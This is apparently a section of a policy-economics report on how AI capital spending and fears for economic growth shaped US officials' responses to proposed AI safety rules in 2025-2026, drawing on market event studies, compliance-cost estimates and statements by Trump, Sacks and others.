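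Nobody can tell from prices alone how investors reacted to the proposed slowdown, because Amodei's essay also made other claims that could affect prices. He wrote that AI was advancing drastically faster than before, which might increase demand for chips, and that a serious accident could be months away, which would be bad for almost every company.

### Why some of the biggest spenders gained

Luria argued that a slowdown would hurt the companies that sell AI equipment far more than the hyperscalers that buy it. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have to keep building while models improve quickly, but if progress slows, they can stop adding capacity and earn money from what they already have. He compared this to Amazon after the pandemic, when it built fewer warehouses and its cash flow surged because the existing ones stayed in use.

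If the four largest hyperscalers cut their planned 2026 spending by a tenth, they would save about $73 billion and more than double their free cash flow of $62 billion, before counting any lost sales. David Wagner, a portfolio manager quoted by Xinhua, similarly argued that slower capital spending might hurt corporate profits but would improve free cash flow, which would give share prices some support.

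Dan Ives, a technology analyst, thought AI capital spending was safe. If OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up, which would mean more building, and China was not slowing at all. The chance to catch up could also explain why Meta's shares rose, but it explains less well why chip shares fell, since chipmakers don't much care which developer uses their chips.

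If Luria is right, a slowdown would protect some household wealth through gains for hyperscalers, but those gains would come from canceling construction and equipment orders. What happened on September 14 could therefore somewhat reassure officials worried about retirement accounts, but not those worried about work for electricians in Ohio.

Foreign producers would bear much of the loss on equipment, which would limit the damage to American GDP. South Korea's main share index fell 3.3 percent that day, about seven times as much as the S&P 500.

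### Oil, interest rates and other news

Investors had other worries on September 14. An attack had shut down an important Saudi pipeline, and Brent crude oil neared $110 a barrel. The yield on 10-year US government bonds touched 5 percent for the first time in nearly three years. Higher yields make borrowing more expensive for households and companies. Traders saw an 88 percent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that Wednesday.

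These potential confounders matter to an event study only to the extent that they changed that day, and most changed little. The 10-year yield rose from 4.96 percent on Friday to 4.98 percent at the end of Monday. Brent closed 1 percent higher. Most traders already expected the rate rise because of a speech by the Fed's chair in late August and strong economic data since then.

When oil prices retreated around midday, the Nasdaq recovered more than half of its early loss, but the chip index stayed down almost 6 percent. Higher oil prices therefore probably explain some of the morning's fall in the broad market, but much less of the fall in chip shares.

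The differences between companies are better evidence of what moved share prices than the size of any one fall. Adobe rose 5.3 percent, Intuit 5.5 percent and Autodesk 7.8 percent. Shares in software companies like these had dropped earlier because investors expected AI products to undercut them, so a slowdown would give them more time. Higher interest rates or oil prices would be unlikely to lift Autodesk that much and lower Marvell by 7.3 percent on the same day.

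Some of the losses had more specific causes. Altman had said over the weekend that OpenAI would probably not go public until 2027, which delayed a large payout for SoftBank. AI shares had also been under pressure for some time because investors thought they were too expensive, and nervous shareholders may have been waiting for a reason to sell.

### The November plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei called for a federal law that would require developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace the development of the most capable models more generally. Amodei still considered a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

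Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve future models. Anthropic set itself a wait of only 14 days. It also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The article, from Reuters, linked the shorter wait to investor pressure to keep up with competitors. The mathematician Olle Häggström ridiculed the 14-day wait as far too short (Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

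Anthropic's shares, listed on the Nasdaq less than two weeks earlier, rose about 8 percent in early trading and closed up 15.86 percent, adding $190 billion to the company's value, according to *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026). The chip index gained 2.74 percent, Nvidia 1.37 percent and Alphabet 7.4 percent. The S&P 500 rose 0.65 percent.

The market reaction does not show that investors like slowdowns, because they had other reasons to buy Anthropic's shares. The shares had fallen below their initial price the week before, which attracted bargain hunters. Reuters also reported that day that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Shares in cybersecurity companies jumped, and the discovery may have impressed investors in Anthropic too. Economists could not run a normal event study on Anthropic because it did not have a year of earlier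 share prices.

The rise in chip shares is more informative because it came after a leading developer had delayed a large training run and asked Congress to limit the speed of AI development. Investors may have thought that a 14-day wait would barely affect demand for chips, or that Congress would not pass the stricter parts of the plan. Either way, they did not treat the word "pacing" as a reason to sell, although they appear to have done so in September.

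### Studies of other AI rules

Academic event studies of AI rules mostly concern Europe, and their results are mixed. An International Monetary Fund working paper, *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), examines share prices around April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act. Companies that combined a deeper presence in the EU with faster hiring of AI staff earned higher returns. The paper's explanation is that experience with European regulators helps a company cope with new rules, and the effect was stronger for companies with earlier compliance experience. The result suggests that regulation can give some companies an advantage, but because the study compares companies with one another, it doesn't establish whether the proposal raised or lowered the value of AI companies as a group.

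*Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?* (Keil, Martin and Schiereck, 2026) examined 526 announcements about AI by large European companies between 2015 and 2024. Share prices fell by an average of 0.176 percent over three days, and references to rules such as the AI Act made no significant difference. This is weak evidence of how investors react to the rules themselves, because they usually know about a law before a company mentions it.

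Italy's ban on ChatGPT had much larger effects. The country's data protection authority blocked the product on March 31, 2023, and Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues compared Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* summarizes their finding that Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7 percent during the ban. These companies lost access to a product that competitors in other countries could still use. A rule requiring testing before release would have a similar effect only if it kept a model from customers for a long time.

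Uncertainty about future rules may itself have a financial cost. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) tests whether US shares that are more sensitive to news about AI risks earn different returns, and finds clear differences between four types of risk. News coverage of these risks peaked mainly around political events, including the passage of the EU AI Act, US executive orders and state laws. Some of the apparent fear of AI in share prices could therefore be uncertainty about what governments will do.

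The best-known American decisions on AI rules make poor event studies because a share price move, or the lack of one, would be hard to interpret. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the safety bill SB 1047 on Sunday, September 29, 2024. The legislature had already softened the bill with amendments making clear that the state would not punish a developer unless its model harmed the public (Fortune, 2024). Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, a year later, about two weeks after the legislature passed it. Investors had read about a draft of Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws weeks before he signed it. The EU likewise set the August 2026 start date for its enforcement powers years in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers most directly affected, also had no publicly traded shares on any of those dates.

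### Compliance costs and capital spending

A simple cost estimate is more useful than share prices for judging disclosure and testing rules. If a law made ten developers each employ 200 more people to write reports, run tests and work with outside evaluators, at $500,000 per person, the total would be $1 billion a year. That is 0.14 percent of what the four largest hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026, and the assumptions are deliberately high. Supplier delays alone reduced Microsoft's spending plans for the year by five times as much.

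Companies have also accepted some of these duties without being legally required to. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to independent assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. They probably wouldn't have volunteered if testing threatened their ability to pay for data centers. The cost of testing would matter more to small developers, but they account for little of the capital spending.

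Federal rules might not replace state ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to go further in most areas and that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. Such a law would add to existing costs. But even if rules in several states doubled or tripled the $1 billion, the total would be tiny compared with capital spending.

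Testing affects companies more through delay than through its direct cost. The FII Institute, a Saudi foundation, cites a survey of more than 1,000 technology firms in which nearly 60 percent of EU and UK developers reported late launches, and a third had removed features to comply with rules. This is limited evidence about frontier safety rules, because the EU AI Act also covers many ordinary uses of AI and companies that dislike a law may exaggerate its effects. The survey also covers products rather than capital spending, and a company that launches a chatbot late in Europe can still build just as many data centers in Texas.

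### Waiting periods, caps and long-term commitments

As Amodei describes the 60-day wait, a company could still sell the new model to customers and continue its research with the previous one. Its billions of dollars' worth of computers could therefore stay in use, which would limit the cost of the wait.

Even if the wait left all of a developer's computing equipment idle, it would cost less than its length suggests. The equipment on Van Nieuwerburgh's representative campus costs $5.6 billion and lasts about six years, so it loses roughly $930 million in value each year. Sixty idle days would waste about $150 million, and 90 days about $230 million. The lost income could be much greater. By the Bank of Italy economists' figures, a single rack of chips could earn $1.1 million to $1.7 million in 60 days. But it could earn that much only if demand were strong, and then the developer could rent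 it to someone else during the wait.

Slower AI progress could reduce demand for new data centers. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate how long waiting periods would postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with an AI model that is only slightly worse.

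If hyperscalers' spending plans slipped by the same four months, they would lose about a third of the increase planned for 2027. Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend about $1 trillion that year, $270 billion more than in 2026. With the delay, they would spend $910 billion, which is $90 billion less than forecast but still about a quarter more than in 2026. The reduction equals a little under 0.3 percent of US GDP, and perhaps half of that or less after subtracting imports and spending abroad. The real effect would probably be smaller, since much of the demand for data centers comes from people using existing models.

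Rules that limit training itself carry more risk. A tight cap on computing power, or a long moratorium that every developer had to obey, would give hyperscalers the reason Luria described to stop building. Each model would stay competitive for longer and so be more profitable to run. But if investors stopped expecting models to improve quickly, they could cut off funding for more projects than the limit directly affected.

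Long-term contracts, such as Alphabet's $924 billion of purchase commitments, would keep spending up at first after such a rule. The danger is greater for developers that have committed to renting computing power for years. Suppose a developer expects $100 billion in revenue, has committed to pay $70 billion for computing and spends $20 billion on everything else, leaving a profit of $10 billion. If a rule reduces its revenue by 15 percent, it still makes $5.5 billion if it can cut its computing bill by the same proportion, but loses $5 billion if the contracts are fixed.

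A developer that kept losing money might default on its contracts. The data center's owner would then lose its tenant, and the lenders who financed the building could lose money too. Governments could reduce this risk by announcing a cap well before it took effect, so that developers signed smaller contracts in the meantime. But orders for new data centers would then fall earlier, while the politicians who passed the cap were still in office.

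## What officials and industry said about growth and AI rules

From November 2025 on, President Trump and his adviser David Sacks argued in public that restricting AI would damage the American economy. They usually gave other reasons too, above all the race with China, and in their best-known statements they did not estimate what a particular safety rule would cost. The most direct evidence that Trump privately feared for the economy comes from anonymous insiders who described his thinking in September 2026. Some economic officials were more open to regulation than he was.

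### The bailout dispute and the "Growth Engine"

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a *Wall Street Journal* conference that a federal "backstop" could help the company finance its data centers. Under the loan guarantee she described, the government would promise to repay lenders if OpenAI couldn't, so lenders would charge less interest and taxpayers would carry part of the risk. Friar wrote within hours that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the next day that the company did not want government guarantees for its data centers. David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, ruled out a federal bailout, reasoning that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models and that if one failed, others would take its place.

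On November 18, Trump wrote on Truth Social that AI investment was helping to make the US economy the "HOTTEST" in the world, and that overregulation by the states was "threatening to undermine this Growth Engine". Bloomberg Law's *Trump Urges Congress to Block State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) reported that he wanted Congress to pass a single federal standard and suggested adding it to a defense bill. He gave no economic figures in the post, but he also complained about "woke AI" and warned that China would catch up.

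Six days later, Sacks cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that AI-related investment accounted for about half of GDP growth in the first half of the year. He posted that a reversal would risk a recession and added, "We can't afford to go backwards". Asianet Newsable mistakenly described the figure as nearly half of GDP. Half of GDP growth was a reasonable summary of the estimates that ignore imports.

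Sacks did not name any rule in his post. A "reversal" could come from a state law, but also from a fall in share prices or from lenders becoming more cautious. Some readers thought he was preparing the public for a bailout. He replied the next day that this interpretation puzzled him, that he had already opposed a bailout and that he did not believe the industry needed one.

Someone can consistently believe that the government can let any one developer fail and still fear a fall in investment across the industry. If OpenAI collapsed, a competitor could rent its data centers. By the same reasoning, a safety rule that cost one careless company a lot of money should not worry anyone concerned about GDP, but a cap on every developer might.

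It is hard to say whether Sacks's promise of no bailout would survive a crisis. Any government has a reason to rule out bailouts in advance, even if it would later grant one, because lenders who expect a rescue take bigger risks. An official who believed that a reversal in AI investment would cause a recession would be under great pressure to prevent it.

### "50%, 60% of our economy"

When Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025, a reporter asked whether he worried more about losing the AI race to China or about AI's threat to humanity. Trump said both, according to *AI Executive Order*, Rev's transcript of the event. He then said AI could be "50%, 60% of our economy" for a time, and that without the order, much of the trillions of dollars' worth of construction under way would halt.

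AI investment was a few percent of GDP, so Trump's figure was too high by a factor of ten or more. He had probably heard an estimate of AI's share of growth and restated it as a share of the economy. Losing half of a year's growth would mean a weak year, but losing half the economy would be worse than the Great Depression. A president who took the figure literally would have good reason to refuse almost any AI rule.

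He probably did not believe it. Earlier in the same remarks, he boasted that the stock market had set its 52nd record in ten months. He credited his election victory and his tariffs, and did not mention AI as a cause.

His explanation of how state laws would stop construction was also odd. He said companies could not get 50 approvals from 50 states, and a single hostile state would be enough to block them. This objection would be fair if every state had to approve each model. California's SB 53, the best-known state law on frontier AI, requires developers to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, but they don't need approval from the state. A data center does need permits, but only from the place where the company builds it.

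The other speakers gave different reasons. Sacks said state legislatures were considering over 1,000 AI bills and had passed more than 100, which created "a confusing patchwork of regulation". He added that the administration would leave child safety laws alone. He did not mention growth. Will Scharf, the White House staff secretary, cited growth, jobs and military superiority together, and said state rules could "cripple the industry".

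Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, compared AI to the internet, which he said President Clinton had regulated lightly and Europe had regulated heavily. He said the American and European economies were the same size in 1993 and the American one was now more than 50 percent larger. Exchange rates and population growth explain part of that gap, and Cruz himself named shale oil and gas as one of its two main causes.

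A speaker Trump called "Scott", evidently Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, said AI would be "the single biggest source of economic growth". He also called the contest with China "pass/fail" and said an expensive missile shield would be useless if Chinese AI could get around it.

Cruz and Bessent were mostly talking about AI's long-run effect on the economy, while Trump's remark about construction was about what companies were spending at the time. Only Trump's argument implies that the economy already depended on AI capital spending, though people conflate the two. Cruz's hopes could come true even if companies built half as many data centers, as long as AI still made workers far more productive. Safety rules also affect AI's long-run prospects and current spending differently. A testing requirement that prevented a serious accident could improve those prospects even if it slightly reduced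 spending this year.

### Sacks and the 75 percent

In January 2026, Sacks argued against state laws at the World Economic Forum in Davos without appealing to economic growth. Bove (2026), in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*, quotes him worrying that 1,200 state laws would mean "we could lose the AI race". Sacks cited a survey in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought AI did more good than harm. The same day, he attacked a proposed California tax on billionaires as state overreach. Sacks, a venture capitalist who had recently moved from California to Texas, disliked much state regulation and taxation that had no connection to data centers.

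He did use the growth argument with lawmakers. Toward the end of his time in the White House, he told a meeting of technology leaders and lawmakers that AI was a cornerstone of the economy, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described in *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* (Bove, 2026). He criticized efforts to slow AI development for "all the damage that would do to our economic growth".

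Sacks left the post in March and made his best-known statement on May 3, as a private citizen. He wrote on X that AI had accounted for 75 percent of growth in the first quarter and that stopping progress in AI "would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". The Federal Reserve economists, who subtract imports, estimate about half that share for the same quarter.

Even if the figure were right, Sacks's conclusion would not follow. The economy grew at an annual rate of about 2 percent that quarter, so without three-quarters of that growth it would still have grown at about 0.5 percent. A government might well lose an election after several quarters that weak, but growth would not have halted. Companies would also still need data centers to run existing models.

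Sacks opened the post with "Polls may show that AI is not popular, but economic growth is". He may have believed what he wrote about the economy, but he was also telling allies which argument would win public support. The post is therefore better evidence of how he wanted people to defend AI than of why he opposed regulating it.

Other members of the administration had a reason to say less about AI's importance, even if they believed growth depended on it. Bove notes that Bessent had spent months promising growth led by manufacturing, with a "liftoff" in 2026 and 2027. But manufacturing lost nearly 110,000 jobs in 2025, and the whole economy added only 156,000 and would have lost jobs without hiring in health care. Admitting that growth depended on data centers would have meant admitting that tariffs had not yet revived manufacturing.

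### Economic officials who wanted testing

In the spring of 2026, two of the most senior officials responsible for the economy were leaning toward regulating AI. If fear of slowing growth made officials reluctant to regulate, those responsible for the economy should have been the most reluctant.

Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said in May that the Trump administration was considering a process for vetting new AI models similar to the Food and Drug Administration's process for drugs. A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the agency approves it, so a similar process for AI would have amounted to licensing. Raw Story's *Top White House official forced to clean up mess*, citing *Politico*, reports that the idea alarmed the industry for most of a day. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then posted that the administration's strategy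 "empowers America's great innovators, not bureaucracy".

Bessent was impatient for a policy too. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported that month, in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*, that he had privately expressed alarm at the slow pace of work on AI. He thought Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had responded too slowly to Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at hacking.

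The draft order would have created government testing for advanced models. Trump called it off on May 21, and *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, played a key role in persuading him. *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Fortune, 2026) says the administration saw the AI sector as an engine for the expansion Trump had promised. That is the reporter's summary of the administration's outlook, and it is less informative about this decision than the report of who lobbied Trump to cancel the order.

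A Treasury secretary's interest in testing makes sense if he thinks about the whole economy, as Fred Block expected officials to do. He would have to deal with a hacking tool that could break into banks, and a few weeks of testing would be a small burden by comparison. The pressure against the order came from a venture capitalist and the head of a company that builds AI models, which looks more like instrumental power. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose job is also to promote the economy, wanted Washington to stay out of the way, according to an *Atlantic* report summarized in Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026). That report describes both Wiles and Bessent as open to regulation.

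### The golden goose

In the summer of 2026, Trump made an economic case for data centers. After New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, halted new ones so that lawmakers could study their effects, Trump called the lost taxes and jobs "LIQUID GOLD" in a July post (reproduced in Griffing, 2026, *Trump Pushes Hard For Data Centers*). On August 31 he wrote that communities without data centers would end up "backwards and poor", and warned, "If we kill the Golden Goose, you will only have yourselves to blame".

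Trump's golden goose post attacked local opposition to data center construction, most of which was about electricity bills, though people sometimes quote it as though it concerned AI safety. He also said that plenty of other places wanted the data centers. If so, a town that refused one would lose the tax revenue, while national investment would hardly change. The threat to build in another town has much less force against a federal rule, which would apply there too.

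The jobs may also disappoint the towns that get them. Bove cites the American Edge Project, a pro-technology advocacy group, which counted nearly 2,800 data centers announced or under construction. The group expected them to create nearly 700,000 permanent jobs and 4.7 million temporary ones, or about 250 permanent jobs per data center. Researchers at Brookings found that the local benefits of a typical large data center decline substantially once construction ends.

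With the midterm elections close, Trump tolerated Republican opposition to data center construction, which he said was making the country rich. Washington Examiner's *Trump says communities that don’t build data centers* (2026) reports that he told reporters earlier in August, "If a Republican's against the data center, that's OK with me". He made no similar allowance two weeks later for people who wanted to slow AI development.

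### A public hoax and a private worry

Trump at first reacted fairly mildly to Dario Amodei's September 12 call for a slowdown. Speaking in Ireland that weekend, he blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that "won't happen", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Trump Slams Artificial Intelligence Critics As 'Negative Forces'* (2026). He acknowledged that AI needed some regulation, though PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) notes that he offered no specifics. He also said he did not want to give up America's lead over China.

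By Monday Trump was calling the danger from AI a "HOAX" and the push for limits a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He came closest to an economic argument when he asked why an industry's leaders would ask for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He was predicting harm to the companies and did not mention GDP or retirement accounts.

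That same day Trump called Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, during an on-stage interview at a conference run by the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. The two agreed that people were too alarmed about AI. Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown. Altman, who buys computing power, had accepted that a slowdown would be expensive and wrote that "pacing will be well worth this cost". Their positions match the share price moves that Monday, when chipmakers fell and several of their biggest customers rose.

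Sacks also treated the warnings as politically motivated. He and his co-hosts had called them a coordinated "psyop" connected to the elections, according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026). He also suggested that a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Ten days after the hoax posts, Trump was still calling for the government to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts his position even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

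Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026) summarizes a September 18 *New York Times* report on the debate inside the White House. Insiders said privately that Trump's combative stance was really about the markets, because he feared that any pause in AI-driven growth could send the wider economy into a sharp decline. Sacks had especially influenced this view. Zuckerberg and Huang had given Trump similar warnings directly, but they mainly argued that losing ground to China mattered more than domestic safeguards.

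The insiders' account is the best evidence that a top official believed the growth argument. Trump had little to gain by inventing the private fear they described, and it differed from what he was telling the public. But the insiders are anonymous and were describing someone else's reasons. An aide who wanted a safety policy might also rather say that the president was worried about markets than that he was uninterested in the danger.

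If the insiders were right, structural and instrumental power worked together. Trump's fear for the economy would reflect structural power. The instrumental power would lie in the warnings that shaped how much he feared, which came from Sacks and were repeated by men with a great deal of money at stake. The industry's size alone does not explain the fear, since Bessent and Hassett could see the same figures.

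### Bessent on systemic risk

In October 2026 AI shares were falling sharply, and investors had begun to question how much the hyperscalers were spending. On October 21 Bessent dismissed the idea that the AI boom posed "systemic" risks to the economy in remarks to the *Financial Times* (Ruberry, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). Eleven months earlier Sacks had said that a reversal would risk a recession.

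The two statements can both be true. Economists call a risk systemic when one failure can spread through the financial system, as happened in 2008. A fall in AI spending could cause an ordinary recession without spreading in that way. But the contrast is a problem for the growth argument, because if a sharp fall in AI shares did not endanger the system, a testing requirement with far smaller effects would not either.

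Bessent's public statements are weak evidence of what he privately expected. A Treasury secretary who says the financial system is in danger may start a panic, so he would probably have sounded calm in any case. The growth argument is biased the other way, because opponents of regulation gain by making the economy sound fragile. Officials therefore had good reasons to reassure investors about the boom while warning legislators that it was fragile.

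### The critics' version

Critics used the claim that the country could not risk slowing AI to explain the government's behavior. Joseph Politano had already done this for tariffs in October 2025, when he inferred that the administration spared data center equipment to protect a valuable source of economic growth.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), published three days before Trump signed his order on state laws, is an early account that covers both the economy and safety rules. It describes an alliance between Trump and Silicon Valley to beat China and "rescue an economy that's treading water outside of the AI boom". The same passage says that Trump had rolled back regulations and played down safety concerns. It does not say that economic weakness caused the deregulation, and it gives equal weight to the race with China.

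Two days after the hoax posts, David Dayen, an editor at the left-leaning magazine *The American Prospect*, argued in *Will an AI Slowdown Tank the Economy?* (2026) that once a country stakes so much on one technology, that technology "can't be permitted to fail or even slow down". He added that guardrails strong enough to slow the boom would be "catastrophic for stocks".

Dayen concedes in the same article that Wall Street had barely reacted to the weekend's warnings, so his prediction of catastrophe has no market evidence behind it. He could still be right, since investors may have thought that Trump would never allow a real slowdown. But his prediction goes well beyond most economists' estimates for any rule short of a severe cap on training. Critics like Dayen need the growth argument to be believable, so they tend to repeat its largest numbers. He calls AI "the only boomlet in the economy"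 in much the same spirit as Sacks.

He argues that slowing down was in the financial interest of OpenAI and Anthropic because they were paying for the computing power, while their suppliers and financiers needed them to speed up. That would answer Trump's question about why an industry's leaders would ask for regulation. It also means the industry had no single view for the government to defer to. Amodei had told *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with AI companies governing themselves. That same month, Trump was presenting state regulation as a threat to growth.

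Some politicians were willing to restrict AI capital spending directly, which a safety rule would do only as a side effect. Senator Bernie Sanders called in December 2025 for a moratorium on building data centers, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, wanted more limits on them.

### Justifications and motives

The table gives the subject of each main statement. The last column lists the reasons other than growth that the speaker gave at the time.

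| Date | Speaker | Rule or limit at issue | Economic figure | Other reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nov. 18, 2025 | Trump | State AI laws | None | China, patchwork of laws, "woke AI" |
| Nov. 24, 2025 | Sacks, White House adviser | None named | About half of growth | None |
| Dec. 11, 2025 | Trump | State AI laws | "50%, 60% of our economy" | China, patchwork of laws |
| Jan. 21, 2026 | Sacks, White House adviser | State AI laws | None (no growth argument) | China |
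| May 3, 2026 | Sacks, out of office | Any stop to AI progress | 75% of growth | Technology leadership |
| Aug. 31, 2026 | Trump | Local opposition to data centers | None | China |
| Sept. 14, 2026 | Trump | Slowdown and federal guardrails | None | China, "hoax" |

Sacks used his two figures when discussing a reversal or a complete stop, while Trump used his to defend an order against laws that mostly required neither. Trump gave no figure in September 2026, when the subject was an actual proposal to slow frontier AI. China appears in five of the seven rows. A speaker can mention China and growth together, but concerns about the two don't always lead to the same policy. For example, someone worried about China might welcome tests that keep the best American models secure.

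Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) makes national security the main explanation. If American technological leadership is a security imperative, the administration can call any slowdown dangerous, regardless of its effect on GDP. Ideology is another possible explanation. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes Sacks as saying that a "doomer industrial complex" was using fear to win regulation favorable to itself. It also quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as complaining that international efforts to govern AI spread "a general atmosphere of fear". Neither remark depends on the level of AI capital spending. Basu thinks AI appealed to Trump for several reasons, including the stock market, the contest with China, the attention of rich technology executives and the chance to defy experts. By September, in Basu's view, Trump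 saw the boom as his own and the call for safety as an attempt to deny him his place in history.

The timing also makes growth less likely to have been Trump's original motive. He revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight when he returned to office in January 2025, six months before the first widely quoted estimate that AI was sustaining US economic growth. He can't have been responding to that estimate, although he may already have expected AI investment to help the economy.

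Growth better explains why Trump did not change his mind later. The failures of AI systems in the summer of 2026 led some officials who had favored unregulated growth to take the dangers more seriously, according to Raw Story's summary of the *Times* report. By then, AI investment and the value of the shares Trump liked to talk about were both far larger than when he took office. Fear of losing both could have kept him from following his advisers, but so could his dislike of Amodei or his conviction that the warnings were a Democratic trick.

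Trump's public statements don't show which of his reasons drove his policy, because he gave them all at once and each supported the same policy. If his views on China alone would have led him to reject a slowdown, he would have rejected it even without an AI boom. The growth argument may have mattered more to members of Congress who had no strong view of their own. Sacks evidently thought it would persuade them, since it was the argument he made at their meeting.

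## What governments did about AI rules while the boom lasted

American governments added AI rules as AI capital spending grew. In the summer of 2025, no state or federal law imposed safety duties on the developers of frontier models. By December 2026, California and New York had laws requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois had passed a law requiring outside audits. The White House was also asking to examine new models before release. But most of these duties were light, the strictest federal restriction lasted only a few weeks, and Congress had not passed any binding safety law.

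The constraint claim predicts that officials blocked or weakened rules that threatened investment, and did so more often as investment grew. The table lists the main American decisions and shows whether officials gave growth as a reason.

| Date | Decision | Vote or signature | Growth as a stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 1, 2025 | Senate removes a ten-year ban on state AI rules | 99–1 | No |
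| Sept. 29, 2025 | California's SB 53 | Governor Newsom signed | Yes, as compatible with the law |
| Dec. 11, 2025 | Order against state AI laws | President Trump signed | Yes, but secondary to AI "dominance" |
| Dec. 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Governor Hochul signed | No |
| June 2, 2026 | Order on voluntary review of new models | President Trump signed | Competitiveness, as a reason to delay it |
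| June 2026 | Limits on foreign access to Anthropic's models | Commerce Department directive | No |
| Sept. 29, 2026 | Voluntary safety accord | President Trump and six companies signed | Trump backed more data centers the same day |

### Congress and the ban on state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. State legislatures were considering more than 1,000 AI bills at the time, according to Tene in *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine*. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tried to save the ban by negotiating a weaker version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that Blackburn then backed out. She joined Democrats on an amendment to remove the ban, and the Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1.

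Opposition to the ban was weaker than the 99 votes to remove it suggest, because the ban had no chance once the compromise had collapsed, and even Cruz voted to remove it. But Republican opponents had leverage, because the budget bill then passed the Senate by only 51 to 50 and the House by 218 to 214, as Inside Privacy reports.

They objected mostly to the ban's effect on the states. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans valued their states' existing AI rules and did not want to put popular internet grants at risk. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the House bill without noticing the ban, called it "a pause for 10 years in federalism" (MeriTalk). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill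 in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*).

This vote is weak evidence about the growth argument, because the first widely quoted estimate of AI's role in growth appeared four weeks later. The November attempt is a better test, because by then Trump was calling AI investment a "Growth Engine" and asking Congress to put preemption into the annual defense bill. House Republican leaders gave up in early December for lack of support. According to Tech Policy Press, the AI provisions in the defense act that passed cover how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use the technology. So publicity about AI's share of growth had not produced a majority for preemption, even in a Congress that Trump's party controlled.

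### What the December 2025 order could do

Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), that gives the attorney general 30 days to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws. An executive order can direct federal agencies but can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to convince a judge that the law is invalid, for example because it interferes with commerce between states.

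The other tools are also indirect. Under the order, the Commerce Department must list "onerous" state laws within 90 days and deny those states part of their remaining federal broadband money, as far as federal law allows. Other agencies should consider similar conditions on their grants. The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones, and the Federal Trade Commission must explain when a state law forces companies to deceive customers. Each step could take months and end in court, but the risk of losing grants might still deter a state from passing a new law.

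The order mentions "trillions of dollars of investments", but as something the administration had already achieved. Its stated aim is American "dominance" in AI. Its stated objections are that state laws vary from state to state, push ideological bias into models and reach beyond state borders. The only state law it names is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which is not a safety rule in the sense used here. A passage about unconstitutional disclosure requirements could apply to laws like SB 53.

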